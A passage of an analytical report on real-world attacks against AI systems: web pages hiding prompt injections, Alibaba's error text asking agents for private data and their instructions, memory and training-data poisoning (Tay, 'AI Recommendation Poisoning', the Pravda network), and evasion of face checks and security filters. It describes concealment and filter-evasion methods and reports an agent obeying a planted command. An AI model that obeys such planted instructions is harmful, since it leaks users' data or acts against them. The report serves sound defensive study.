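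Unit 42 found 24 injection attempts in the page, most of them variations on this message. The repetition makes sense because the attacker could not know how the reviewing system would read the page:

- **Extracted text.** Some copies used letters of zero size, matched the background colour or sat far outside the visible screen. A parser that drops formatting would pass these on to the model, as it would white text in a court filing.
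- **Raw code.** Other copies were in parts of the page's code that a browser does not display, including labels attached to page elements and data inside an image file.
- **The finished page.** A script decoded further copies after the page had loaded, following a delay, so a scan of the original code would miss them. It also drew some text as a picture, for systems that recognise words in images.

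Only one of the 24 copies had to work. The attacker also disguised the wording to get past filters that search for known phrases. Some copies had invisible characters between the letters, or used Cyrillic letters in place of identical-looking Latin ones. The attacker split other copies across several page elements, encoded them or translated them into other languages. One copy imitated the punctuation of a data file, apparently so that the reviewing software would accept a forged "approved" result as its own.

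Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a working advertisement checker, so this case is an attempted bypass, although its account is headed "The First Real-World AI Ad Review Bypass". The shop the button led to suggests a real scam. But the page's code labelled the techniques by name and number, which is odd because the labels would help anyone inspecting it. The page's author may have copied or generated a list of published tricks without knowing much about which ones worked.

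The attacker used prompt injection for evasion, to make a classifier pass something it should reject. A filter trained to recognise scams might still catch the page from its visible content, because the hidden text doesn't make the fake discount look more genuine.

### Other pages seen by Unit 42 and Forcepoint

In March 2026 Unit 42 described this page again, along with twelve numbered cases from its monitoring of the web.

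| What the page told an AI system to do | Cases | Unit 42's severity rating |
|---|---|---|
| Send $5,000 by PayPal, make a donation, buy running shoes or subscribe to a paid plan | 4 | High |
| Delete a database, or delete files and crash the machine | 2 | Critical |
| Give out sensitive information, such as a company's contact list | 1 | Critical |
| Treat an imitation of a betting company's site as the official one | 1 | High |
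| Rate a job candidate "extremely qualified", or write only praise for a spa | 2 | Medium |
| Produce nonsense, or print the word "cabbage" five million times | 2 | Low |

The ratings measure how much damage an instruction would do if an agent carried it out, regardless of whether any agent would. A short comment telling AI systems to delete their database is rated "critical", although it would have no effect on a system without a database or permission to delete one.

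Unit 42 classed 28.6% of all its detections as attempts to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% as attempts to destroy data. It put attempts to get past content moderation at 9.5% in the text and 5.5% in the description of a chart. The higher figure is probably right, because with the lower one the chart's shares add up to only 95.5%. Like Google in its survey, Unit 42 gives no total from which to work out the number of pages.

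Unit 42 also found that 37.8% of the injections were in plain view, often in places such as a page footer. All of these would pass a check that compares a page's code with what a person sees, as Brazil's National Council of Justice recommends for court filings.

The security company Forcepoint published ten examples in the same week as Google's survey, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. They are in a post by Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. One of them, the $5,000 PayPal request, was also on Unit 42's list. Some of the others had aims that do not appear among Unit 42's twelve cases:

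- One asked for a secret API key, which is a password that programs use, and told the model to hide "the flag".
- One used a fake security assessment to send agents to a site's administration page.
- One claimed that the copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page, and suggested a poem about corn instead.
- One imitated an internal Anthropic control code in order to make a model refuse to respond.

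Sewani concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but does not document any agent that acted or any victim. Some of the examples also have more innocent explanations. In hacking competitions, a flag is the secret that players try to find, so the request for an API key may have been part of a puzzle. Sewani calls the PayPal request "a weaponized payload", but Unit 42's list shows that the PayPal account had the same name, Shifty Pumpkin, as one of the two sites carrying the request. A prankster seems at least as likely as a thief to have set it up.

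Sewani also takes the shared wording on different sites as a sign of organised tools. Copying would explain it just as well, and seems to explain the shared wording of prompts in arXiv preprints. Khodayari and colleagues found a small number of templates, which fits either explanation.

Financial motives appeared again later in the year. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Other planted instructions are intended to change what an assistant remembers about its user.

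### Alibaba Cloud's error message

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer received a prompt injection from their own cloud provider at the start of December 2026. The developer, who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX, had an AI agent that was using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool to look up cloud resources. After about an hour of normal use, requests to the computing, database, billing and identity services began to fail. Some of the failed requests returned 7,153 bytes of English text written for an AI agent.

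The text presented itself as a message from an "analysis proxy" that needed the client to identify itself. It asked the agent to send:

- the user's login name and the email address in Git, the software that tracks changes to code
- the computer's public IP address and details of any cloud server it was running on
- which agent and model were in use, according to the settings stored on the computer
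- where the project's code was kept online
- what the agent had been told to do, its operating instructions and limits, and which tools it could use.

Alibaba did not need any of this to answer the queries. The request for operating instructions was also an attempt at prompt extraction. Cornelißen (2026), in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection*, adds that the text threatened to reject agents that did not comply and promised that compliance would unlock further requests. The agent was supposed to send the data to an address on Alibaba's domain, so a company that let its agents connect only to its cloud provider would not have blocked the transfer.

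The developer sent nothing and looked for the source of the text. An intruder on the network might have altered Alibaba's replies, so the developer repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate, which proves a site's identity. The certificate was valid for Alibaba's domain, and the developer's Mac had no extra certificate that would have let someone intercept and rewrite the traffic. The copy of the command-line tool might also have been corrupted, but the text appeared in a different program too if the request carried the official tool's exact identifying string. When the developer changed that string slightly, the server returned ordinary errors.

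These tests came from one person's computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the result. Alibaba then confirmed that it had sent the prompt. In a statement on the social network Weibo on 2 December, it said that frequent calls through an AI agent had triggered an anti-abuse policy, which blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the environment the task was running in. The company said it did this to tell suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use, and that it would use the information only for security. It promised to take such countermeasures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts.

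Alibaba had reason to worry about automated probing. In October, *AI Agents Linked to Tencent Cloud Probed Alibaba's Amap, Researchers Say* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported more than 2,600 attempts by AI agents against Alibaba's map service. There is no evidence that the error message was a response to these attempts.

The explanation also does not fit all of the developer's results. Alibaba blamed a high rate of requests, but a single request with the right identifier produced the text. The Hacker News suggests that the earlier hour of heavy use may have left some trace tied to the developer's setup, which would explain why the other forum user saw nothing. But Cornelißen says the text came back even without an access key, so the trace would probably have to be tied to the developer's internet connection rather than the account.

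Cornelißen also reports that James Kettle, a researcher at the security company PortSwigger, published the same text about 40 minutes before the developer's trouble began. Kettle had received it while using an AI tool to test a target in a private bug bounty programme. Nobody has confirmed a connection between the two incidents. The target might have belonged to Alibaba, or Alibaba and the target's owner might have used the same anti-bot product or copied the same prompt.

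Alibaba has not said how many customers' agents received the text or whether any of them sent data back. It would know best, because any replies would have gone to its servers. Until it discloses this, there is public evidence only of an attempt.

Alibaba's text was prompt injection, even if the motive was good, because it gave the agent instructions that neither its developer nor its user had asked for. Alibaba asked for private data, whereas ICML, in its trap for reviewers, asked only for two harmless phrases. Alibaba could have blocked the customer's requests simply by returning an error saying that there were too many.

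### Measuring successful attacks

A count of planted instructions measures how many people have tried planting them and how many pages they control. Writing an instruction takes almost no effort, and the count is the same whether or not any agent reads or obeys the instructions. The surveys by Google, Unit 42 and Forcepoint are therefore evidence of interest among attackers, and of a good deal of interest among pranksters and annoyed site owners.

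The counts can also be too low. Alibaba's text would not have appeared in Common Crawl, because the server sent it only in reply to requests with a particular identifier. A criminal can also show one page to AI agents and another to everyone else. Google's finding that most attacks were crude may partly reflect where it looked, since a skilled attacker has good reason to keep a working method out of a public archive.

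To calculate a success rate, researchers need to know how many agents read an instruction and how many then followed it. The companies that run agents have the best data on both, if they keep records of the pages each agent read and what it did next. They could look up visits to the sites on Unit 42's list and check whether the agent went on to open a payment page or run a command. PayPal and Stripe could check for payments made through the links on those pages. For the Alibaba case, Cornelißen advises developers to search their agents' records from late November onwards for distinctive words in the error message, then check whether the agent read its configuration files and sent anything.

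Agents do sometimes obey these orders. Cornelißen mentions ARTEX, a framework that tests a system's security by trying to break into it. ARTEX labelled the output of its tools as untrusted, but the model still ran a planted command.

Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing injected instructions. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when given a page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure, which can show a model that a sentence comes from a comment or a header. Keeping the structure is an easy improvement for developers whose software strips pages down to plain text. The trials tested only summaries, so they do not show how often an agent would follow injected instructions to send money or delete files.

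In 2026, Irarrázaval invited the public to email a working AI assistant, an OpenClaw agent named Fiu, and try to make it reveal a file of secrets (*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, 2026). Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few simple rules against obeying emails. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 messages, and none of them obtained the file.

Datadog's engineers cited Anthropic's estimate that an attacker had a 21.7% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries against the same model. At that rate, 6,000 emails should have produced a dozen or more leaks. The conditions of the challenge probably explain some of the difference. Irarrázaval had told Fiu not to reply to emails, so most participants could not see which approaches came close and improve on them. Fiu also processed emails in batches at first, and an obvious attack early in a batch made it more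 suspicious of the rest. After about 500 emails, it wrote in its memory that it was probably the subject of a security exercise. An agent that meets one planted instruction among thousands of ordinary web pages has no earlier attacks to alert it.

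## Poisoned chatbots, assistant memories and training data

Fiu, the assistant that did not reveal its secrets despite 6,000 hostile emails, probably benefited from a note in its memory that it was being tested. Attackers can also try to plant notes in an assistant's memory, or to corrupt other material a system learns from. The damage from poisoning can last long after the message or web page that caused it.

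### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. It imitated a young American and used people's replies to refine how it talked, according to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*. Microsoft said on Tay's website that the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

Some users set out to make Microsoft's chatbot Tay offensive. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* recounts that within hours it was repeating political and racial abuse and then producing its own. Ingram's *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016) reported that it denied the Holocaust and insulted a prominent game developer. Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours.

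Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft Research, apologised on 25 March. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), he wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this specific attack. He did not describe the flaw that users had exploited.

Users attacked Tay while it was deployed, but it is unclear how much of the attack was poisoning. A bot that repeats a user's sentence hasn't necessarily learned anything. The abuse that Tay composed itself fits poisoning better, although a bot can also pick up its tone from the current conversation.

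### Companies that write themselves into an assistant's memory

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to add themselves to the notes that assistants save about their users, a practice it called "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

The method starts with a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's web page, or a similar link in an email. Most major assistants accept a prompt as part of a web address, so the button can open the visitor's assistant with the company's prompt filled in. The prompt combines the summary request the visitor expects with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it saves the instruction as if it were the visitor's own preference.

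Varonis used the same kind of link in Reprompt, its attack on Copilot. Microsoft says the planted prompts "execute automatically" after a click, but its illustration shows the text in the assistant's input field. If the user still has to send it, they have a chance to notice the extra request.

Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI services in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies came from 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipe sites. One sold security products. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, mistakenly reports more than 50 companies.

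All the companies were real businesses, and they didn't need much skill. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools that help websites add these buttons, including a code package called CiteMET. Promoters advertise the tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory", much as earlier marketers sold tricks for ranking higher in search results.

The survey probably missed many buttons, because a button's link appears in email only if somebody sends it. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked. Every prompt it found contained phrases such as "remember" or "in future conversations", but this may partly reflect how it searched. The queries it published for customers search for a short list of such words, and a company could evade these queries by asking the assistant to keep its name in mind.

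Microsoft did not show that any of these 50 prompts changed a recommendation. It followed one example from the click to the saved memory, using a fictional website called productivityhub. The assistant's memory then listed the site as a trusted source, which shows that an outsider can write to that memory. The report's account of a finance chief who spends millions on the wrong cloud supplier is also fictional. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several methods reported earlier no longer worked on Copilot.

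Researchers could test the remaining step fairly easily by asking an assistant the same shopping question many times, with and without the planted memory, and comparing the answers. The effect might be small for most of the prompts Microsoft printed, which are instructions to treat a website as a good source and don't mention buying anything. Some companies inserted whole advertisements, with product features and selling points, which seem more likely to influence an answer about that kind of product.

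A poisoned memory leaves evidence. Most assistants let users read their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, but by the time users check, they may have forgotten the click that created the entry.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that publish pro-Russian material in many languages. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages. The sites write nothing themselves and copy from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, a tactic called "LLM grooming".

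The sites could influence a chatbot if a developer collected their articles as training data, or if the chatbot found them through a web search while answering a question. Both count as poisoning in this report's broad sense if somebody planted the articles for that purpose.

The best-known measurement comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, which tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, they debunked the claims in 48.2% of their answers and were inconclusive in 18.2%. NewsGuard's audits use innocent questions, leading questions and requests that a propagandist might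 make. DW, the German broadcaster, quotes Sadeghi as saying that all three types produced misinformation.

The 33% figure shows little about the network's influence without a baseline. In NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), a general audit from the same month, 11 chatbots repeated false claims in the news 30.9% of the time, so the network's claims were repeated only slightly more often than false claims in general. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that these "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", but nobody has shown how many of them any model used.

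The evidence of intent is also weak. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". He had an obvious reason to exaggerate to that audience.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8%), almost all from Copilot, and four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

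They attribute these citations to "data voids", subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. A chatbot that searches for a story found only on Pravda sites will probably cite a Pravda site. All 34 citations came in response to prompts about narrow claims, such as detailed stories about biological laboratories, and the three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none.

Data voids are a reasonable explanation for the citations, but they don't rule out an attack, because somebody could fill a void on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whereas a campaign to exploit data voids would focus on obscure subjects. Their test also provides little evidence about training data, since a model could repeat a false claim it learned in training without citing anything.

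They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, which is fair, and for mixing up claims that chatbots repeated with claims that chatbots flagged as false. The second criticism is harder to reconcile with the separate debunking figure that The Decoder reports, but without the full scoring rules, nobody outside NewsGuard can check how it classified each answer.

Larger studies followed in 2026. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) generated questions automatically from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a report from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, examined what assistants told voters during Latvia's parliamentary election. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) instead looked for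 the worst case, using only subjects that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover.

| Study | Questions | Answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories spread by the network | From ten chatbots | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, ten of them about narrow claims | 416 from four chatbots | 5% supported the claim |
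| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000, drawn from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 from five models | Under 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when asked about them |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The 2026 Latvian election, in three languages | 18,263 from four assistants | 34.6% of Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources |
| GDI | Claims in known data voids | 256 from two models | About 70% repeated the claim, often with a caveat |

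The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. GDI also counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it named the Russian source and expressed doubt. When asked whether Russia had captured the town of Volnoye, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral Large once simply answered yes. GDI's rates for answers that presented the claim as true are lower, at about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral.

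Other tests in 2026 produced results between these extremes. The think tank Demos studied a different Russian outlet and found that about one in six of 3,000 answers supported the outlet's claims, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR tested Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked them, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

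The Latvian study is the most useful for judging the Pravda network because it separates the network from Russia's other outlets. Pravda sites made up only 1% of the citations to hostile-state sources. Most went to openly Russian state media and institutions, and the share did not rise before the election. Answers in English cited hostile-state sources more than twice as often as answers in Latvian (9.8% against 4.0%). Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the citations mainly to how assistants choose sources, not to coordinated interference. They also found these sources most often on well-documented subjects, so data voids cannot explain that pattern.

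Excluding the known propaganda sites may not help much either. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers matched to those sites fell from 30 of 34 to 1 of 34. But a similar number of answers agreed with the false claim with and without the list (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is small, but the result makes sense if the same claims are available elsewhere, as they would be for a network that only copies content.

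Pravda sites have appeared in some chatbots' answers through search, occasionally as support for a false claim. No public evidence shows that they changed what any model learned in training. Even the effect through search counts as a realised attack only if the network's operators were targeting chatbots, which researchers have inferred but not proved.

### The container registry case

Case AML.CS0028 in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue covers tampering with AI models in container registries. A container is a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run, sometimes including an AI model, and a registry is an online store of containers. The security company Trend Micro submitted the case and described it as "based on a real-world data poisoning attack".

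Its own research describes no such attack. In *Silent Sabotage*, Oliveira and Fiser scanned the internet and found 8,817 registries that were supposed to be private but required no password. Judging by the servers' responses, about 70% of them also seemed to accept uploads. The two researchers did not upload anything themselves, but an independent researcher had put harmless packages into 3,719 open registries. Oliveira and Fiser found 1,453 different AI models in the registries they analysed further.

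They then simulated an attack in a mock-up by downloading a container, altering the parameters of the model inside, and putting the repackaged container back in the registry. Any system that later fetched the container would run the altered model. Nearly half of the models they had found used a format called ONNX, which has no built-in signature to reveal such a change. This attack would corrupt the model itself without touching its training data, whereas the cache poisoning at Cline corrupted software.

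The article's reference to a "Smart City incident" adds to the confusion. The drivers who receive false fines in its opening are imaginary. Oliveira and Fiser found exposed registries belonging to companies that sell traffic and face-recognition systems to cities, but they say they spotted the weaknesses before attackers exploited them. The copy of the ATLAS entry in PromptRiskDB's *AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack* correctly labels the case an "exercise", because the attack was only a demonstration.

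It is less certain that nobody else had found these registries earlier. Anyone could have downloaded from them and altered many of them, and Oliveira and Fiser list missing access logs among the common faults. An owner who had kept a checksum, a short code calculated from the original file, could compare it with one calculated from the current model and detect any change. Without a checksum or a clean copy, the owner would have to notice the model misbehaving, which might happen only on the few inputs the attacker had chosen.

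### Why poisoning is hard to confirm

Poisoned training data is harder to investigate than an altered file, because investigators may have no clean version of the model for comparison. They would need to show that the suspect material was in the training data, that it changed the model's behaviour, and that somebody planted it for that purpose.

The material may have entered the data months or years before anyone notices a strange answer, and the original web page may have changed or disappeared by then. AI companies also reveal little about their training data, as Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* points out. Claims can reach a model through a respectable site, too. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia cited Pravda sites, so a model could learn the network's claims from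 Wikipedia even if its developer had excluded the network. ISD, a research institute, found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of chatbot answers, but concluded that limited access to data made it impossible to tell whether grooming was happening on a large scale.

A bad answer is weak evidence by itself, because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, two Gemini answers to the same prompt differed about 17% of the time in whether they supported the false claim. Mistral's eight answers about Volnoye ranged from repeating the claim as fact to saying there was no evidence for it. A chatbot can also invent a falsehood that was never in its data. Alyukov and colleagues thought this unlikely in their test, because several chatbots supported the same false claims and none cited an invented web address.

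Even a consistent bias may not come from an attack. If much of the Russian-language material on a subject comes from state media, a model trained on a fair sample of it will probably reflect those outlets' view. The outlets may have written the articles to persuade people, with no thought of AI. A model deliberately poisoned with the same articles would give the same answers, so nobody could tell from the output alone whether there had been an attack.

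Developers can take precautions without settling the question. *TildeOpen LLM* filtered its Russian-language data for propaganda and excluded the Pravda network's sites. A developer could test whether such sites affect a model's answers by training two small models on data that is identical except that one set includes the sites. Comparing their answers would measure the effect on those two models, but it would not show why somebody published the articles.

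## Evasion of face checks and security filters

Evasion changes only the input, not the target system, so investigators can prove it without reconstructing years of training data. They can also trace the payments if the attacker is after money. The ATLAS catalogue includes two evasion frauds that ended in convictions, one against a government platform in Shanghai and one against California's unemployment benefits.

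### False invoices in Shanghai

Chinese companies use official invoices to document their expenses, and a company that buys a false invoice can claim an expense it never had. To issue the invoice, the seller needs a registered company, preferably one registered in somebody else's name.

In January 2021, prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou District announced charges against two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. The state-run Xinhua Daily Telegraph described the method that March. Anyone registering a company online had to pass a face check on a government platform. The group bought strangers' portraits and identity details for 30 yuan (less than $5) a set and used an app to turn each portrait into a video of the person nodding, blinking and opening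 their mouth. A modified phone then sent the platform this video instead of its camera feed.

A face check like this compares the applicant's face with the one on file and also looks for signs of a live person. The comparison correctly found a match because the video showed the right face. The liveness test wrongly accepted the video because it contained the movements the test looked for. Biometrics specialists call this an injection attack, which is unrelated to prompt injection. In a presentation attack, by contrast, someone holds a photo or mask up to a working camera.

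One expert quoted by Xinhua recommended 3D face recognition, and another wanted phone makers to build in a security module that stops other software from taking over the camera. The module seems the better defense against this attack, because 3D recognition would help less if an attacker could replace the depth data too.

The members who specialised in face checks charged 25 to 300 yuan per job. They also got past the face check in an app that manages electronic business licences, then added clerks' identities so that the invoice sellers could use the licences. In other cases, they opened accounts to collect new-customer bonuses.

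Xinmin Evening News reported in October 2021 that prosecutors discovered the face-check business through the invoice case. Those involved were convicted of infringing citizens' personal information. That offence concerns the stolen identities, so it does not depend on whether deceiving a face check is itself a crime. Neither newspaper says how many identities the group used or what first drew attention to the invoices.

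The best-known figure for the case, reported in China as 500 million yuan (about $76 million), was the total value written on the invoices. MITRE ATLAS misleadingly says the two people "were able to fraudulently collect $77 million", and MITRE's 2023 fact sheet calls this sum "losses". The sellers would have kept only a fee, and the state would have lost only the tax that the buyers avoided. At China's standard corporate tax rate of 25%, false expenses of 500 million yuan would save the buyers at most about 125 million yuan ($19 million) in corporate tax.

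ATLAS also lists the target as the tax office's face recognition service. Xinhua reports that the check was part of company registration on a government platform, which it does not name.

### Wigs and forged licences in California

California's Employment Development Department (EDD) hired a private company, ID.me, to verify identities before the EDD processed unemployment claims. Between October 2020 and December 2021, Eric Jaklitsch of New Jersey filed at least 180 false claims for more than $7.5 million in benefits. The U.S. Department of Justice's *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison* (2023) says he took names, birth dates and Social Security numbers from the dark web. The EDD approved dozens of the claims. Jaklitsch had debit cards sent to addresses he controlled and withdrew the money from cash machines. The government lost at least $3.4 million.

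The release mentions "numerous individuals" but gives no number, so the 180 claims are only a rough guide to how many identities were stolen.

ID.me compared a photo of an identity document with a selfie. According to MITRE ATLAS, Jaklitsch obtained fake driving licences that combined victims' details with photos of himself in various wigs, then wore the matching wig in each selfie. The face comparison was correct, since both pictures showed the same man, but ID.me wrongly accepted the licences as genuine.

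Better face matching would not have stopped either fraud. The Shanghai attackers used the victim's real face without a live person present, and the California fraud used a live person whose face was not that of the person being impersonated. To catch forged licences, a verifier can check them against the issuing state's records or search for the same face in other accounts. That search requires keeping a searchable collection of customers' faces, which many people would object to.

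ID.me identified Jaklitsch as a possible fraudster in an internal investigation and referred the case to federal law enforcement. The Justice Department does not say what prompted ID.me's investigation.

Jaklitsch's sentence of six years and nine months also covers an earlier fraud that involved no face check. In July and August 2020, he or people working with him obtained more than $1.2 million in pandemic loans in the names of businesses that had not applied. The loan programme required little documentation and relied on applicants to declare that their information was true.

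Both government cases are realised attacks, but on AI systems only in a fairly broad sense, because much of the work was buying stolen identities and, in California, forging documents.

### Proofpoint and Cylance

Two well-known cases from 2019 involved commercial security products, and in both the attackers were researchers.

Proofpoint's email filter scored each message and left the score in the message's headers, the technical information that travels with an email. Researchers at Silent Break Security sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores and extracted the model by training a copy on them. They could then study the copy to learn what earned a good score and write malicious emails that evaded the real filter.

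The flaw received a CVE identifier, and NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* lists versions of the product up to 8 September 2019 as affected. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the severity as low (3.7 out of 10). That seems reasonable, since the attacker gains only a better chance of delivering an email and must still persuade someone to act on it.

Removing the scores from the headers would make this attack much harder without changing the model. An attacker could still check which messages arrived, but would learn far less from that than from a score.

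Cylance, a company owned by BlackBerry, sold a malware detector based on machine learning. Such detectors extract features from a file, such as pieces of text, and score them. Researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber found that adding text copied from a video game's file gave almost any file a safer score. Malicious programs still worked because the added text sat unused at the end of the file.

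Skylight reports in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the bypass worked on all ten leading malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The analysis, the bypass and the blog post took about a week in total. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution* describes the same tests.

Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019 without telling the company first, because the researchers "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability". They called the bypass "universal". In *Resolution for BlackBerry Cylance Bypass*, BlackBerry (2019) disputed this and said that the technique bypassed one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The two statements differ partly because Skylight meant that one piece of text worked on nearly any file, while BlackBerry pointed out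 that the product had other defences. The detection figures do not show how many of the 384 programs could have run and done damage with every component switched on.

BlackBerry said on 21 July that it had fixed the scoring on its own servers and would update customers' computers within days. It later asked SE Labs, an independent testing company, to check the fix, according to BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019).

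MITRE ATLAS labels both cases as exercises, and this report counts them as demonstrations. But Skylight published a working method before a fix existed, so criminals had at least three days to copy it.

### Later attacks on identity checks

ATLAS has since added a second entry on the camera trick used in Shanghai, this time as a demonstration. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* reports that the scenario came from internal testers at iProov, which sells face verification. KYC, or "know your customer", refers to the identity checks that banks and similar companies must make. In the scenario, an attacker uses software to replace the live camera feed, as the Shanghai group did with its modified phones.

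The scenario provides little evidence of how often criminals succeed this way, and iProov benefits from concern about the problem. A vendor's count of blocked attacks would have a similar limitation, because it would leave out the attacks that succeeded. Criminal cases are better evidence of success, but they come late. For example, Jaklitsch was sentenced 17 months after his last false claims.

In November 2025 ATLAS added deepfake detection to its list of countermeasures, naming biometric verification as one use. A detector that looks for unnatural movement might have caught the animated portraits in Shanghai, but it would not have caught Jaklitsch, whose selfies were real photos. A deepfake detector is also a classifier, so attackers can try to evade it.

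### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The general evasion method that researchers found in 2013 relies on calculating gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to small changes in its input. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that attackers outside the laboratory rarely do this because simpler tactics work. They reason that an attacker chooses the method that reaches the goal with the fewest resources, and that a sensible defender deals with the most likely attacks first.

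Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system could not confidently classify 9,000 samples, which experts had to sort by hand. Most of these were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small number of the rest and found evasion techniques that had been known for decades. They have published screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

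In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, contestants submitted pages and saw how the detector responded, aiming to use as few of these queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winning team was the last, so the number of queries doesn't reflect the time people spend thinking. Researchers usually measure how difficult an attack is by the number of queries. Among 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

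Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam detection, where the model is only one obstacle. The first layers block attacks made in bulk, including attempts to learn from repeated queries. Deep learning is used mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. Attackers do not see the verdict immediately, so they have trouble telling which change helped.

The experts saw only phishing pages about which the detector was uncertain, so they would have missed any attack that made it confident a page was harmless. The AI Incident Database could miss such attacks too, because a victim of an optimised phishing page would probably report it as ordinary phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge on their slides that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

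### The argument against the cases

The Xinhua Daily Telegraph article on the Shanghai fraud also describes a demonstration by RealAI, a company with roots at Tsinghua University. Its researchers used one photo of a person to calculate a pattern for a pair of glasses. Wearing such glasses, they unlocked 19 smartphones in 15 minutes and got past the face checks of more than ten financial and government apps. Optimised inputs therefore worked on Chinese face checks at about the time of the fraud, but the criminals used an animated photo. They did not have to design anything for a particular model, and their method worked on many apps for a few dollars a time.

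Jaklitsch's use of wigs supports the argument even more clearly. So does his loan fraud, where he had no reason to try anything harder because a false declaration was enough.

The 2019 demonstrations fit less well. Skylight's text from a video game was very easy to reuse, but finding it took a week of skilled analysis. Silent Break's attack on Proofpoint is the closest of the four cases to the academic method, because the researchers copied the model and used the copy to work out how to fool the original. Other early ATLAS entries follow the same pattern. Kaspersky's researchers used gradients to get malware past one of the company's own detectors, and MITRE's testers calculated and printed a pattern that fooled a commercial face identification service. ATLAS classes both as exercises.

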